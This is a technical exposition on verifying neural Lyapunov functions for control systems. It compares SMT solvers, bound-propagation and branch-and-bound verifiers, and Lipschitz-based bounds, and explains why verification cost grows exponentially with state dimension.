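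The number of weights doesn't explain these times either. The networks with two layers of 30 have four times as many weights and biases as those with three layers of 10, yet dReal checked the two-layer networks at least 10 times faster in every comparison. The length of the written-out formula fits better. In two dimensions, state variables appear in it about 4,400 times for two layers of 10, 112,000 for two layers of 30 and 444,000 for three layers of 10, which ranks the networks in the same order as their verification times. The number of multiplications in the shared graph (about 290, 2,070 and 510) would rank them differently. But three network sizes aren't enough to show which measure matters, because a third layer also gives errors another step to build up.

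### Does a longer formula explain the bottleneck?

Zou and colleagues argue that the Lie derivative of a neural Lyapunov function becomes much more complex as the dimension grows because it is a sum over all the state variables. They say this creates a severe bottleneck for tools that call a verifier repeatedly.

Their best evidence is the comparison of single solver calls on a six-dimensional system, where networks took far longer to check than short symbolic formulas. With V = x₁² + … + x₆², which their method found for this system, most cross terms cancel and V′ has only nine terms. dReal checked it in 7 milliseconds. For a similar system with ten variables, V′ has 14 terms and the check took 2 milliseconds. So a higher dimension does not by itself make the check slow, and the form of V clearly matters. However, the comparison of solver calls covers only six dimensions. It shows that a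 complicated V′ is slow to check there, but not how the time to check a network changes as variables are added.

The formula also grows too slowly to account for the measured times. All the counts above are polynomial in n once the number of layers or the degree is fixed. On the epidemic model, FOSSIL's candidates and the system's equations are both quadratic, so V′ is cubic and has at most 20 terms for three communities and 120 for seven. FOSSIL's time for the whole loop increased about 245-fold, compared with this sixfold increase in terms. The 20,000-fold increase for α,β-CROWN between the two-dimensional systems and the cartpole is even harder to explain by the formula's growth, because the written-out gradient of a given network is only four times as long in four dimensions as in two. The cartpole's equations and networks also differ from the others, but those differences would have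 to account for a very large remaining increase.

Some short formulas are expensive to check, too. On the Lorenz system, where FOSSIL timed out, its quadratic candidates give a V′ with no more than 20 terms. Zou and colleagues' own results include a similar case. For a model of a power grid with four state variables and energy losses in its lines, they found this Lyapunov function:

V = ω₁² + ω₂² + (ω₂ − sin δ₁ + sin δ₂)²

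Here δ₁ and δ₂ describe the phase angles at two points in the grid, and ω₁ and ω₂ the frequencies. The formula fits on one line, but dReal needed 621 seconds to verify it, about 300,000 times as long as for the ten-variable system.

Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking the decrease condition for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof uses only a region on which V is affine and a system with quadratic equations. V′ is then a quadratic polynomial, which has at most 66 terms in ten variables, but checking whether it is positive anywhere in a region with flat sides can still be very hard.

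The same V′ can also take much longer to bound with one verifier than with another. The timings of dReal and α,β-CROWN on identical candidates differed because the two programs searched and bounded V′ differently.

The claim is therefore best read as a partial explanation. A longer formula makes each bound slower to compute and usually looser, and with looser bounds the verifier must use smaller regions. The number of regions grows most steeply. Halving a box once along every axis produces four smaller boxes in two dimensions, 64 in six and 1,024 in ten. Better bounds reduce the number of regions but don't change how it grows. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses bounds on the network's second and third derivatives to verify much faster than earlier methods, but reports that the computation needed for branch-and-bound still grows rapidly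 with the state dimension.

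## How do SMT solvers check the conditions, and why does their search grow exponentially?

SMT solvers search for a state that violates the Lyapunov conditions, and a candidate passes only if they prove that no such state exists. dReal divides the domain into boxes and bounds the formulas on each one. The number of boxes it may need grows exponentially with the state dimension. Z3 uses exact algebra instead of boxes, but its worst-case running time grows even faster.

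### The question

Chang and colleagues put the question to the solver in this form:

Is there a state x in D with x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ε where V(x) ≤ 0 or V′(x) ≥ 0?

The constant ε excludes a small ball of radius √ε around the equilibrium. The question is phrased as a search for a single bad state because solvers handle that more easily than a statement about all states. Abate and colleagues also split the question at the "or" and run a separate search for each condition. The candidate fails if either search finds a bad state, and passes if both prove that none exists.

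For formulas that contain functions such as tanh, Edwards and colleagues list iSat3 and CVC5 as alternatives to dReal.

### How dReal searches

dReal relies on interval constraint propagation, which Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, describe as a cycle of pruning and splitting. The solver starts with one box that covers the domain and then repeats these steps:

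1. Take a box from the list of boxes still to be checked.
2. Prune it, which means using the inequalities to cut off parts that cannot contain a violation, until nothing more comes off.
3. If nothing is left, discard the box.
4. If something is left and one of its sides is longer than a set minimum, split it in two along that side and add both halves to the list.
5. If every side is shorter than the minimum, stop and report a possible violation.

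If the list runs out, no violation exists.

The skew-symmetric example from the previous section shows what pruning can do. In two dimensions, before anyone cancels terms, its Lie derivative is

V′ = −2x₁² − 2x₂² + 2x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₂

On the square where both variables run from 0.5 to 1.5, bounding each term separately gives V′ ≤ 3, which doesn't rule out a violation. But a violation needs V′ ≥ 0, so 2x₁² can be no larger than the other three terms together. Those add up to at most 4.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 3.5, so x₁ can be at most 1.32. This shorter range for x₁ lowers the upper limit on x₂ to 1.22, which in turn lowers the limit on x₁ to 1.05. The sixth cut brings the limit on x₂ below 0.5, which eliminates the whole square without the solver having to split it.

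In six dimensions the same rule is almost useless, because there are 15 pairs of variables instead of one and the errors from all of them enter every cut. Pruning does nothing to a cube in the corner nearest the origin unless its sides are shorter than about 0.098, and at that size the plain bounds nearly suffice, so the solver has to rely almost entirely on splitting.

Solvers use many pruning rules, some stronger than this one. Gao and colleagues proved that the search gives correct answers as long as the pruning rule it uses never enlarges a box, never discards a real solution and leaves only boxes that might still contain one.

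A valid candidate can take much longer to check than an invalid one, because the solver must eliminate every box to prove that the conditions hold, but needs only one small surviving box to report a violation.

### The tolerance

Because the solver stops splitting at a finite size, it can't always distinguish a point that violates the condition from one that barely satisfies it. dReal handles this with a user-chosen tolerance δ. For inequalities, *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) defines the relaxed question by replacing each t ≥ 0 with t ≥ −δ. For the decrease condition, the relaxed question is whether V′ ≥ −δ anywhere.

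dReal then gives one of two answers. "Unsat" means that the original question has no solution, so this answer is a proof. "δ-sat" means only that the relaxed question has a solution. The reported state may be a real violation, or it may be a false alarm where V′ is, say, −0.005 and δ is 0.01. If the relaxed question has a solution but the original does not, dReal may give either answer.

A larger δ therefore never makes a proof wrong. A user who gets too many false alarms can lower δ and run the solver again, but a smaller δ may require smaller boxes.

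Gao and colleagues prove that the relaxed question always has a computable answer by evaluating the formulas on a grid so fine that none of them changes by more than δ/4 between a state and the nearest grid point. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension. If V′ changes by at most 0.01 when every variable moves by at most 0.01, and δ is 0.01, the grid needs about 400 points along each axis of a unit box, which makes 160,000 points in two dimensions and 4 × 10¹⁵ in six. Instead of building this grid, dReal tries to discard large boxes early, but it isn't guaranteed to succeed.

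### Counting the boxes

The skew-symmetric example is simple enough that we can count the boxes exactly. We divide the region where every variable runs from 0.5 to 1.5 into equal cubes of width w and bound each term of V′ separately, without pruning.

The hardest cube is the one nearest the origin, where every variable runs from 0.5 to 0.5 + w. Each −2xᵢ² is at most −0.5 there. For each pair of variables, 2xᵢxⱼ is at most 2(0.5 + w)² and −2xᵢxⱼ is at most −0.5. Together they contribute 2w + 2w², although they really cancel. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the upper bound on V′ is

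−0.5n + n(n−1)(w + w²)

This is negative when (n−1)(w + w²) < 0.5. The width w must be below 0.366 in two dimensions, 0.0916 in six and 0.0528 in ten. Each axis is one unit long, so it needs 2n − 1 intervals, which is 3, 11 and 19 in these cases. The whole region needs (2n − 1)ⁿ cubes.

The dimension n is the exponent in this formula because the region has n axes to divide, and it also increases the base because more pairs make the bound looser. If three intervals per axis were enough in every dimension, ten dimensions would take only 59,049 cubes.

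Adaptive splitting improves on the uniform grid by using larger boxes where V falls faster. In this example, the boxes can widen in proportion to their distance from zero. Suppose each axis is divided so that the upper end of every interval is c times its lower end. The bound is then negative on every box if (n−1)(c² − 1) < 2, so c can be up to about 1.18 in six dimensions and 1.11 in ten.

| State dimension | Equal cubes | Boxes that widen with distance |
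|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3² = 9 | 3² = 9 |
| 6 | 11⁶ ≈ 1.8 million | 7⁶ ≈ 118,000 |
| 10 | 19¹⁰ ≈ 6 trillion | 11¹⁰ ≈ 26 billion |

At a million boxes per second, the ten-dimensional check would take 71 days with equal cubes and about seven hours with widening boxes. Even with widening boxes, the count still grows exponentially with the dimension. dReal splits boxes as it searches, so it can only approximate the widening pattern.

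Cancelling the opposing terms first would make a single box enough in any dimension, but a tanh network rarely allows this cancellation, as the previous section explained.

Real searches can also grow much more slowly than this grid. Between three and seven dimensions, the number of equal cubes rises about 500,000-fold, while FOSSIL's time on the epidemic model rose about 245-fold. The grid has only 125 cubes in three dimensions, and dReal is still used for systems of that size. For example, the 2026 paper *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* used dReal on a system with three state variables to certify a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height.

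### Z3 and exact algebra

Z3 can decide without a tolerance whether polynomial constraints are satisfiable. Its method, NLSAT, picks values for the variables one at a time. When no value of the next variable satisfies the constraints, NLSAT computes a region around the earlier values where the same conflict holds and rules out that whole region.

The two-variable system from the first section, x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and x₂′ = −x₂, shows how this works. Take the disc of radius 100 and V = x₁² + 2500x₂². A violation of the decrease condition would be a state other than the origin with

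2x₁²(x₂ − 1) − 5000x₂² ≥ 0 and x₁² + x₂² ≤ 10,000

Suppose the solver tries x₂ = 2. The first inequality then requires x₁² to be at least 10,000, but the second allows at most 9,996, so no value of x₁ works. To see how far this conflict extends, the solver computes a resultant, a polynomial in x₂ alone that is zero wherever the boundaries of the two inequalities meet. Here its roots are those of

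x₂³ + 2499x₂² − 10,000x₂ + 10,000

This has no root between 1 and 100, so the failed attempt at x₂ = 2 rules out that entire range. The solver completes the proof with one attempt between 0 and 1, one between −100 and 0, and a check of the points between these ranges. Only the origin satisfies both inequalities, so it is the only point the solver has to exclude.

Dividing the region into boxes works poorly for this candidate. At the edge of the disc near x₂ = 2, V′ is only −8, but it is the difference between two terms of about 20,000 each. A solver that bounds the terms separately needs boxes less than a thousandth of a unit wide there. Such small margins may be one reason FOSSIL, using dReal, timed out on the larger region for this system, where Z3 had succeeded.

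The algebra takes much more computation as variables are added. Eliminating one variable produces resultants, eliminating the next produces resultants of those, and their degrees multiply. *More is Less* (Promies, Nalbach and colleagues, 2025) gives the worst-case growth as d^(2ⁿ), which is doubly exponential in the number of variables n, where d is the highest degree of any variable. For d = 2, this is 16 for two variables and about 2 × 10¹⁹ for six. The roots also tend to be irrational, and *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) notes that NLSAT has to calculate with them exactly.

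NLSAT avoids much of this work by examining only the ranges around its failed attempts. Promies and colleagues reduce the computation further by replacing complicated boundaries with flat ones closer to the failed attempt. The solver then rules out a smaller region after each failed attempt but computes that region faster, and in their experiments the gain in speed could outweigh the loss.

Abate and colleagues' timings suggest that the degree of V affects running time more than the number of neurons does. At a radius of 100, their loop finished in about two minutes with one layer of 200 neurons but timed out with two layers of five neurons each. Only adding a layer raises the degree of V. These times include training, so the solver may not account for all of the difference.

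### Where the margin vanishes

dReal's tolerance and its boxes cause the most trouble where V′ is close to zero, which means near the equilibrium and, for some kinds of V, near the edge of the region of attraction.

In the skew-symmetric example, V′ is −2 times the squared distance from the equilibrium. With δ = 0.01, dReal may report a false alarm at any state within 0.07 of it. Making that radius ten times smaller requires making δ one hundred times smaller. Outside the excluded ball, V′ is at most −2ε, which shows why Chang and colleagues set δ far below ε.

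The box width also has to shrink in proportion to the distance from the equilibrium, because the error in the bound on V′ is roughly proportional to the width times the distance, while the margin is proportional to the distance squared. Each time the excluded radius halves, the solver needs another shell with about as many boxes as the previous one, each half as wide. Going from a radius of 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ takes about 13 more shells. That is manageable in two dimensions, but the number of boxes in every shell grows exponentially with the state dimension n.

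The edge can be worse. Liu and colleagues give the one-dimensional system x′ = −x + x³, which converges to zero from anywhere between −1 and 1. Their construction, which makes V rise to 1 at the edge of the region of attraction, allows V = x² here. Its Lie derivative is

V′ = −2x² + 2x⁴ = −2x²(1 − x²)

This is −0.31 at x = 0.9, −0.039 at 0.99 and −0.004 at 0.999. With δ = 0.01, dReal may report a false alarm at any x beyond about 0.9975.

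If the solver bounds −2x² and 2x⁴ separately on an interval from l to u, it can prove the decrease only when u² < l. An interval that starts at 0.9 can reach about 0.949, and one that starts at 0.99 can reach about 0.995. Each interval covers only about half of the remaining distance to the edge at x = 1.

In one dimension, halving the distance between the certified region and the edge of the region of attraction takes one more interval on each side. In n dimensions the edge is a surface, and covering it with boxes half as wide takes about 2ⁿ⁻¹ times as many boxes, which is 2 times as many in two dimensions, 32 in six and 512 in ten. Certifying the last few per cent of the region can therefore take more computation than certifying the rest. Liu and colleagues stopped short of the edge even in two dimensions, where the highest level they certified for the Van der Pol oscillator was V = 0.90.

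Rescaling V doesn't remove the problem. In the one-dimensional example, V = −½ ln(1 − x²) has V′ = −x², which stays well below zero at the edge. But the slope of this V grows without limit there, and in several dimensions a steep V makes the bounds looser.

### What the hardness theorems prove

A better solver can reduce the exponential growth in search time, but it is unlikely to eliminate it in every case. Yarbrough and colleagues proved that, for ReLU candidates, checking positivity is co-NP-complete, like checking decrease. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly; here, the proof is a state that violates the condition. A co-NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP.

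The positivity and decrease conditions are hard to check for different reasons. A ReLU network is affine on each of its pieces, so its lowest value on a piece is at a corner. Yarbrough and colleagues point out that checking positivity would be fast given all the corners, so the hard part is finding them. Checking decrease, by contrast, can be hard even on a single piece.

Yarbrough and colleagues base their proof for the decrease condition on a 1987 result by Murty and Kabadi, who showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a quadratic function G reaches zero or more anywhere in a region with flat sides. They write G as a sum g₁ + … + gₙ, use these parts as the right-hand sides of the system's equations, and choose a V whose gradient on the region is (1, …, 1). V′ then equals G, so a fast way to check the decrease condition would also solve the quadratic problem.

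The proof doesn't show that the constructed system has an equilibrium at the origin or that V is positive elsewhere, although the problem requires both. Another construction has both properties and makes the source of the difficulty easier to see. Take n people, some pairs of whom are rivals, and ask whether some division into two groups separates at least k pairs of rivals. This is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-complete. Give each person a state variable between −1 and 1, and let

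f(x) = x · G(x), with G(x) = ¼ · (the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all pairs of rivals) − k + ½

The candidate V = |x₁| + … + |xₙ| is a ReLU network with 2n neurons, and V′ = V · G. So V decreases everywhere in the box exactly when G is negative everywhere. G is largest at a corner, where every variable is −1 or 1. Each corner is a division into two groups, and each separated pair of rivals adds 1 to G. The candidate is therefore valid exactly when no division separates k pairs. (If one does, the system also has equilibria away from the origin.)

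When the candidate is valid, G is at most −½ everywhere, so V′ is at most −V/2. Thin margins therefore do not cause this difficulty.

### Does the problem really belong to co-NP?

Yarbrough and colleagues justify membership in co-NP in one sentence, saying that a computer can check a violating state in polynomial time. This assumes that the state has a short exact description and that the computer can determine the sign of V′ there, but neither is guaranteed for a general f. For example, −(x² − 2)² is negative everywhere except at the square roots of 2, which cannot be written exactly as finite decimals.

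Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) explain in *δ-Decidability over the Reals* that with sines, the exact question is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer every instance, even when the variables are limited to bounded ranges. Yet Yarbrough and colleagues assume only that f is continuously differentiable, and their test systems include sines and neural controllers. The hardness half of their theorem still applies to such systems, because allowing more kinds of f can't make the general problem easier, but the membership half needs restrictions on f.

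Allowing a tolerance brings the question back into NP for many systems. Gao and colleagues proved that the relaxed question is NP-complete for formulas built from addition, multiplication, exponentials and sines, if the variables are bounded and the functions are not nested too deeply. Checking a candidate is the complementary problem, so it is in co-NP if the user accepts false alarms.

These results concern the worst cases as the problem grows without limit, so they don't show that a typical system is hard to check. On the epidemic model, for example, Hyperlyve's individual checks took about as long in ten dimensions as in three.

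The theorems also don't explain why many tools struggle at around six dimensions. In the rivals example, six variables give only 32 possible divisions and ten give 512, which a computer can try in an instant. The box counts are a better guide at this scale, though a solver with tighter bounds can need far fewer boxes for the same candidate.

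## How far do bound propagation and branch-and-bound move the limit?

Since 2024, verifiers that combine tighter bounds with branch-and-bound have certified systems with six and eight state variables, taking from 16 seconds to about ten hours. They need fewer boxes than methods that use only ranges because they can prove the conditions on much larger ones. Each added state variable still multiplies the work, by a factor of roughly four to eight in the published runs.

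### Lines instead of ranges

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that outpaced dReal in Li and colleagues' timings, carries linear functions of the state, rather than ranges, from each step of a calculation to the next. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, describe how this works. The verifier replaces every nonlinear operation with two linear functions, one that stays above it on the whole box and one that stays below. It then passes these bounds through the network until it has a linear bound on the output.

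A system with one state variable and one neuron shows how much the lines help. Suppose the state x becomes tanh(x) at each step, and V = |x|. For positive x, V changes by tanh(x) − x, and the verifier has to prove that this change is negative. For x between 0.5 and 1.5, the true maximum of this change is −0.038.

With ranges, tanh(x) is at most 0.905 and −x is at most −0.5, so the bound is +0.405 and the proof fails. With lines, the verifier can use the fact that tanh bends downwards for positive x, so any tangent lies above it. The tangent at x = 1 gives

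tanh(x) − x ≤ 0.342 + 0.420x − x = 0.342 − 0.580x

The right side is largest at x = 0.5, where it is +0.052. This is much closer but still positive, so the verifier splits the range at 1 and draws a new tangent at the midpoint of each half. The bounds are now −0.014 on the left half and −0.222 on the right, which completes the proof with two pieces. Using ranges alone takes at least five pieces, and the first has to end before 0.55. The lines need fewer pieces because they preserve the dependence of both terms on the same x.

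In a larger network, the verifier starts at the output and works back towards the state. To get an upper bound, it uses a neuron's upper line if the neuron's weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. This leaves one linear function of the state, whose maximum over a box is easy to compute. Several lines are often valid, and the α in the tool's name refers to adjusting their slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. The β refers to a way of using the extra information from splits on individual neurons.

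In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), Yang, Dai and colleagues verified Lyapunov conditions by splitting the box of states rather than the neurons. This is practical because the state has few variables. They also changed the splitting rule to favour cuts through the equilibrium, where the margin falls to zero.

Every box goes through the same matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound thousands of boxes at once. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, by Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, compares the same branch-and-bound method on an ordinary processor and a GPU. Checking the decrease condition for a six-dimensional quadrotor took 1.92 hours on the ordinary processor and 506 seconds on the GPU, which was almost 14 times faster. In two dimensions the GPU made little difference.

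### The extra difficulty of continuous time

In continuous time, the verifier has to bound the products in V′. The graph of a product of two varying quantities curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another, so no plane fits it closely from above or below. The gradient of V also contains the slopes of the activation functions, which verifiers built for image classifiers did not have to bound.

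Li and colleagues added both the gradient and these slopes to α,β-CROWN. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh², which the tool could already bound by relaxing tanh first and then the square. But each relaxation adds error, so they derived lines that bound the whole bell-shaped curve directly. Where the curve bends upwards, the upper line joins its two endpoints and the lower line is a tangent. Where it bends downwards, the upper line is the tangent and the lower line joins the endpoints. Ranges that contain both kinds of bend need a tangent through one of the endpoints. For inputs between 1 and 2, the direct lines are 0.065 apart at the midpoint, while relaxing tanh and the square in turn leaves a gap of 0.083. The sigmoid's slope has the same shape, so they bound it the same way.

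Li and colleagues also avoid repeated verification runs. The sublevel set on which the proof will succeed is usually unknown in advance. Yang and colleagues find the largest one by bisection, running the whole verification at each guessed level and then raising or lowering the guess. Li and colleagues instead adjust the levels during a single run. They start with a band c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂ and split it into boxes. In the box with the worst bound, the program also searches for a real violation. If it finds one, it moves the nearer of the two levels just past it. With a band from 0.1 to 0.9, for example, a violation at V = 0.88 lowers c₂ to just under 0.88. Because the band only shrinks, every box that has already passed remains valid.

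However, a violation in the middle of the band weakens the guarantee considerably. Excluding one at V = 0.45 would require raising c₁ from 0.1 to 0.45, and the proof would then show only that trajectories reach the set where V is at most 0.45. The method therefore suits candidates whose remaining violations lie near the edges of the band.

Neither change makes products easier to bound, and the six-dimensional quadrotor still took 58 hours for a thin band.

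### Discrete time and the six-dimensional quadrotor

In a discrete-time system, where F(x) is the next state after x, V must decrease from x to F(x). The verifier therefore bounds V(F(x)) − V(x), which contains V twice but not its gradient.

Yang and colleagues also reduced what the verifier has to prove. They choose a box and a level ρ, and require that at each state x in the box, either V(x) is at least ρ, or V falls by at least a fixed fraction in the next step and the next state is still in the box. The certified region is then the part of the box where V is below ρ, even if the sublevel set extends beyond the box.

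Earlier methods required V to decrease on the whole box and then certified the largest sublevel set that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues compare this approach with their own on a system with F(x) = 0.9x, where V is the squared distance from the origin. On a square box, the earlier approach certifies only the inscribed disc, which covers 79% of the area, while theirs certifies the whole square. The difference grows with dimension, because an inscribed ball fills only 8% of a six-dimensional cube. On the quadrotor, the earlier approach never succeeded because a search kept finding violations during training.

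A drawback of discrete time is that V hardly changes in one short step, so the verifier has to prove that a small difference between two much larger numbers is negative. Take V = x² and F(x) = (1 − h)x, where h is the step length. If the verifier relaxes the two squares separately, the proof succeeds only on intervals shorter than 0.62 times their distance from zero for h = 0.05, and 0.28 times for h = 0.01. The continuous-time version, V′ = −2x², allows intervals up to 2 times their distance from zero. Discrete time therefore helps most when V is a network whose gradient is hard to bound.

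For the planar quadrotor, Yang and colleagues used a quadratic function for V instead of a network. It has the form xᵀ(εI + RᵀR)x, where training chooses the matrix R and ε is a small positive constant. This V is positive by construction, so only the decrease condition needs checking. The controller was a network with two hidden layers of eight neurons. α,β-CROWN verified the system in 1.1 hours. Shi and colleagues give the volume of the certified region as 3.29, about 0.1% of the box that Yang and colleagues searched.

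That is a much stronger result than one for a thin band, but it doesn't show that discrete time makes a neural V easy to verify in six dimensions, because the quadratic V may account for most of the speed. The proof also concerns a simplified model that advances in 0.01-second steps, with constant acceleration within each. It doesn't cover the difference between this model and the original differential equation.

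Yang and colleagues then studied a quadrotor that measures only its distance to the ground along several lidar rays and must estimate its state from those measurements. The problem has eight variables, four for the true state and four for the errors in the estimate. Verification took 8.9 hours, and the certified region had a volume of 6.7 × 10⁻⁹, less than a thousandth of a per cent of the box.

VNN-COMP, a yearly competition between neural network verifiers, has since added problems of this kind as a benchmark called LSNC-ReLU (LSNC for Lyapunov-stable neural control). For typical instances, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports "unsat" (no violation), with one time of 13 to 16 seconds, another of 9 to 12 seconds, and dashes in the remaining columns, which suggests that only two tools solved them. The times are so similar that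 much of each may be software start-up, which Yang and colleagues found dominated an 11-second run of α,β-CROWN on a pendulum. The benchmark confirms that specialised tools can solve such problems quickly, but it gives little evidence of how the difficulty grows with dimension.

### Training a candidate that is easy to bound

Counterexample-guided training removes violations at individual states but does not favor candidates with tight bounds, so a correct candidate can still take hours to verify. Shi and colleagues therefore put the verifier's bounds into the training loss. Linear bound propagation consists of differentiable operations, so gradient descent can adjust the weights of the controller and V to lower these bounds.

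The method, CT-BaB, works as follows:

1. Cover the box of states with a coarse grid of smaller boxes.
2. Compute an upper bound on the violation in each box, and adjust the weights to reduce the bounds that are positive.
3. After each pass through the data, split every box that still fails. Try a cut along each axis and keep the one that gives the lowest loss.
4. When training ends, give the boxes to α,β-CROWN, which splits any that remain unproved.

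For the planar quadrotor, training began with 46,336 boxes and ended with 29 million, of which 95.6% already passed. α,β-CROWN finished the proof in 49 seconds with these boxes and in 144 seconds without them. Because the conditions are easy to satisfy on a tiny region, a second loss term keeps the certified region from shrinking to almost nothing.

The table compares verification times for the larger systems. V is quadratic in all of them. The last column adds the boxes at the end of training to those that α,β-CROWN visited afterwards:

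| System | State dimension | Yang and colleagues | CT-BaB | Boxes in CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, angle measured only | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 3.5 million |
| Cartpole | 4 | no result | 2.7 s | 3.8 million |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | no result | 16 s | 60 million |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 hours | 49 s | 183 million |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 2.8 billion |

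The certified regions also grew, by a factor of 16 in volume for the planar quadrotor and 164 for the one with lidar. In high dimensions, a much smaller increase in length can produce gains this large. A six-dimensional region that is about 60% longer in every direction has 16 times the volume. Shi and colleagues also list a box twice as long in the tilt angle as the one in Yang and colleagues' paper, which may have contributed to the growth.

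CT-BaB moves some of the verification work into training. It trained for 1.5 hours on the planar quadrotor, compared with eight minutes for the counterexample-guided method, so its total time was slightly longer (1.51 hours against 1.24). On the eight-dimensional system it was faster, taking 2.8 hours against 9. When Li and colleagues ran CT-BaB with five random seeds, training succeeded only once on the cartpole and twice on the pendulum with a small torque limit.

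Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only low-dimensional systems and that verification may become impossible if the dimension is too large. They suggest splitting on quantities inside the network as well as on the state.

### Bounds on higher derivatives

Wei and colleagues' method, from July 2026, makes a neural V easier to verify by restricting the network. They limit the Lipschitz constant of every layer, which is the most the layer's output can change per unit of distance between two inputs. This lets them calculate upper bounds on the second and third derivatives of V from the weights.

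The verifier uses these caps to judge a whole box from its centre. Let Φ be the quantity that has to stay positive, m the centre of the box, and r the vector of its half-widths. The simplest bound is

Φ(x) ≥ Φ(m) − K‖r‖

This assumes that Φ might fall at its steepest possible rate all the way from the centre to the corner. A cap H on the second derivative allows a better one:

Φ(x) ≥ Φ(m) − |∇Φ(m)|·r − ½H‖r‖²

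Here the verifier uses the actual slope at the centre, so the only error comes from how much the slope can change within the box. Halving the box's width cuts the error to a quarter. A further version also uses the actual second derivative and bounds only the third derivative.

Wei and colleagues proved that, for a cube with sides of length 1 and a tolerance δ, the simple bound needs up to about (√n · K/δ)ⁿ boxes and the better one up to about (nH/δ)^(n/2). With K and H equal to 1 and δ = 0.01, the worst-case number falls from 2 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10⁸ in six dimensions, and from 10²⁵ to 10¹⁵ in ten. The better bound halves the exponent on 1/δ from n to n/2, so the exponent still grows with the dimension.

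The second formula requires a twice-differentiable function. V is twice differentiable, but V′ is not, because the controller uses ReLU neurons and clips its output at fixed limits. For the decrease condition, Wei and colleagues derive a separate bound in which the controller's part of the error still shrinks only in proportion to the width of the box, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the same improvement for this condition, which is the harder of the two.

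In practice the decrease condition took far longer to check. These are the GPU times for a V with one hidden layer of 128 tanh neurons:

| System | State dimension | V is positive | V decreases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.31 s | 0.71 s |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | 0.31 s | 1.9 s |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 0.34 s | 1.3 s |
| Cartpole | 4 | 0.35 s | 13 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 0.79 s | 506 s |
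| SCARA robot arm | 8 | 9.1 s | 9.5 hours |

dReal could not verify the decrease condition for the cartpole in four hours, the quadrotor in six or the arm in twelve. α,β-CROWN checked that V was positive on every system, but on the decrease condition it finished only for the pendulum and ran into numerical or internal errors on the others. The gain from higher derivatives appears only as the dimension grows. With the simple bound alone, the same program was faster on the pendulum but failed to finish the cartpole within four hours.

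Verification also takes longer with more layers. The cartpole check took 78 seconds with three hidden layers. Halving the Lipschitz constant of V reduced the arm's verification time to 5.1 hours, but Wei and colleagues warn against lowering the constant too far, because a flatter V has smaller margins and is harder to train.

These are full checks of a neural V in continuous time, and they also allow for limited disturbances such as wind, but the regions are small. The quadrotor's whole box has a volume of 1.45, less than half of what Yang and colleagues certified for a quadrotor with a different mass. The proof for the arm leaves out a ball of radius 0.24 around the equilibrium, and the box extends only 0.5 in its shortest direction. Wei and colleagues also tested a ring of coupled units, where the share of the box they could certify fell from 87% with two variables to 0.85% with eight.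 Much of that decline is geometric, since a ball inscribed in a cube fills 79% of it in two dimensions and only 1.6% in eight.

Wei and colleagues say that very high-dimensional systems, such as large networks, remain a fundamental challenge and that formal verification can eventually become intractable. They propose reducing the dimension or, when a system is made of loosely connected parts, exploiting that structure.

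### What still grows exponentially

The skew-symmetric example from the earlier sections shows which part of the growth tighter bounds can remove. Bounding each term of V′ separately required 2n − 1 intervals along every axis. With linear bounds on the products, the upper bound on V′ in the cube nearest the origin is

−½n + ½n(n + 1)w²

where w is the width of the cube. This is negative as soon as w is below 1/√(n + 1), so the number of intervals per axis grows only with the square root of n:

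| State dimension | Each term separately | Linear bounds on products |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3² = 9 | 2² = 4 |
| 6 | 11⁶ ≈ 1.8 million | 3⁶ = 729 |
| 10 | 19¹⁰ ≈ 6 trillion | 4¹⁰ ≈ 1 million |
| 20 | 39²⁰ ≈ 7 × 10³¹ | 5²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴ |

At a million boxes per second, the ten-dimensional check now takes one second rather than 71 days, but the twenty-dimensional check would still take three years. Better bounds reduce the number of intervals per axis, and so does training V so that the verifier can bound it on larger boxes. But as long as each axis needs more than one interval, the number of boxes still grows exponentially with n.

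The measured growth is consistent with this. CT-BaB's box counts rise 15- to 52-fold when the number of variables goes from four to six or from six to eight, which is about four to seven times per variable. The time for Wei and colleagues' decrease check grew 38-fold from four to six variables and 68-fold from six to eight, or six to eight times per variable. These factors are only rough because the systems and regions differ. If Wei and colleagues' factors held, the arm's 9.5 hours would become two to four weeks for a comparable system with ten variables, and one and a half to five years with twelve. At that rate, the 14-fold speedup from a GPU would offset the added time of little more than one extra state variable.

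## Does a piecewise-linear network make exact checking practical?

A ReLU network removes one source of difficulty because its gradient takes only finitely many values. A verifier can list the pieces of state space where the gradient is constant and check the conditions on each. This works very well for some small networks with up to ten state variables, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the state dimension.

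### A constant gradient on every piece

A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). It is either off, with output zero, or on, with output z. In the first layer, the states where a neuron switches form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Between the hyperplanes of a one-layer network no neuron switches, so V is affine. Each such piece is an activation region. If V has gradient g on a region, its Lie derivative there is

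V′(x) = g₁f₁(x) + … + gₙfₙ(x)

where g₁, …, gₙ are fixed numbers. The activation slopes that made V′ so hard to bound for a tanh network are gone, and the verifier only has to bound f.

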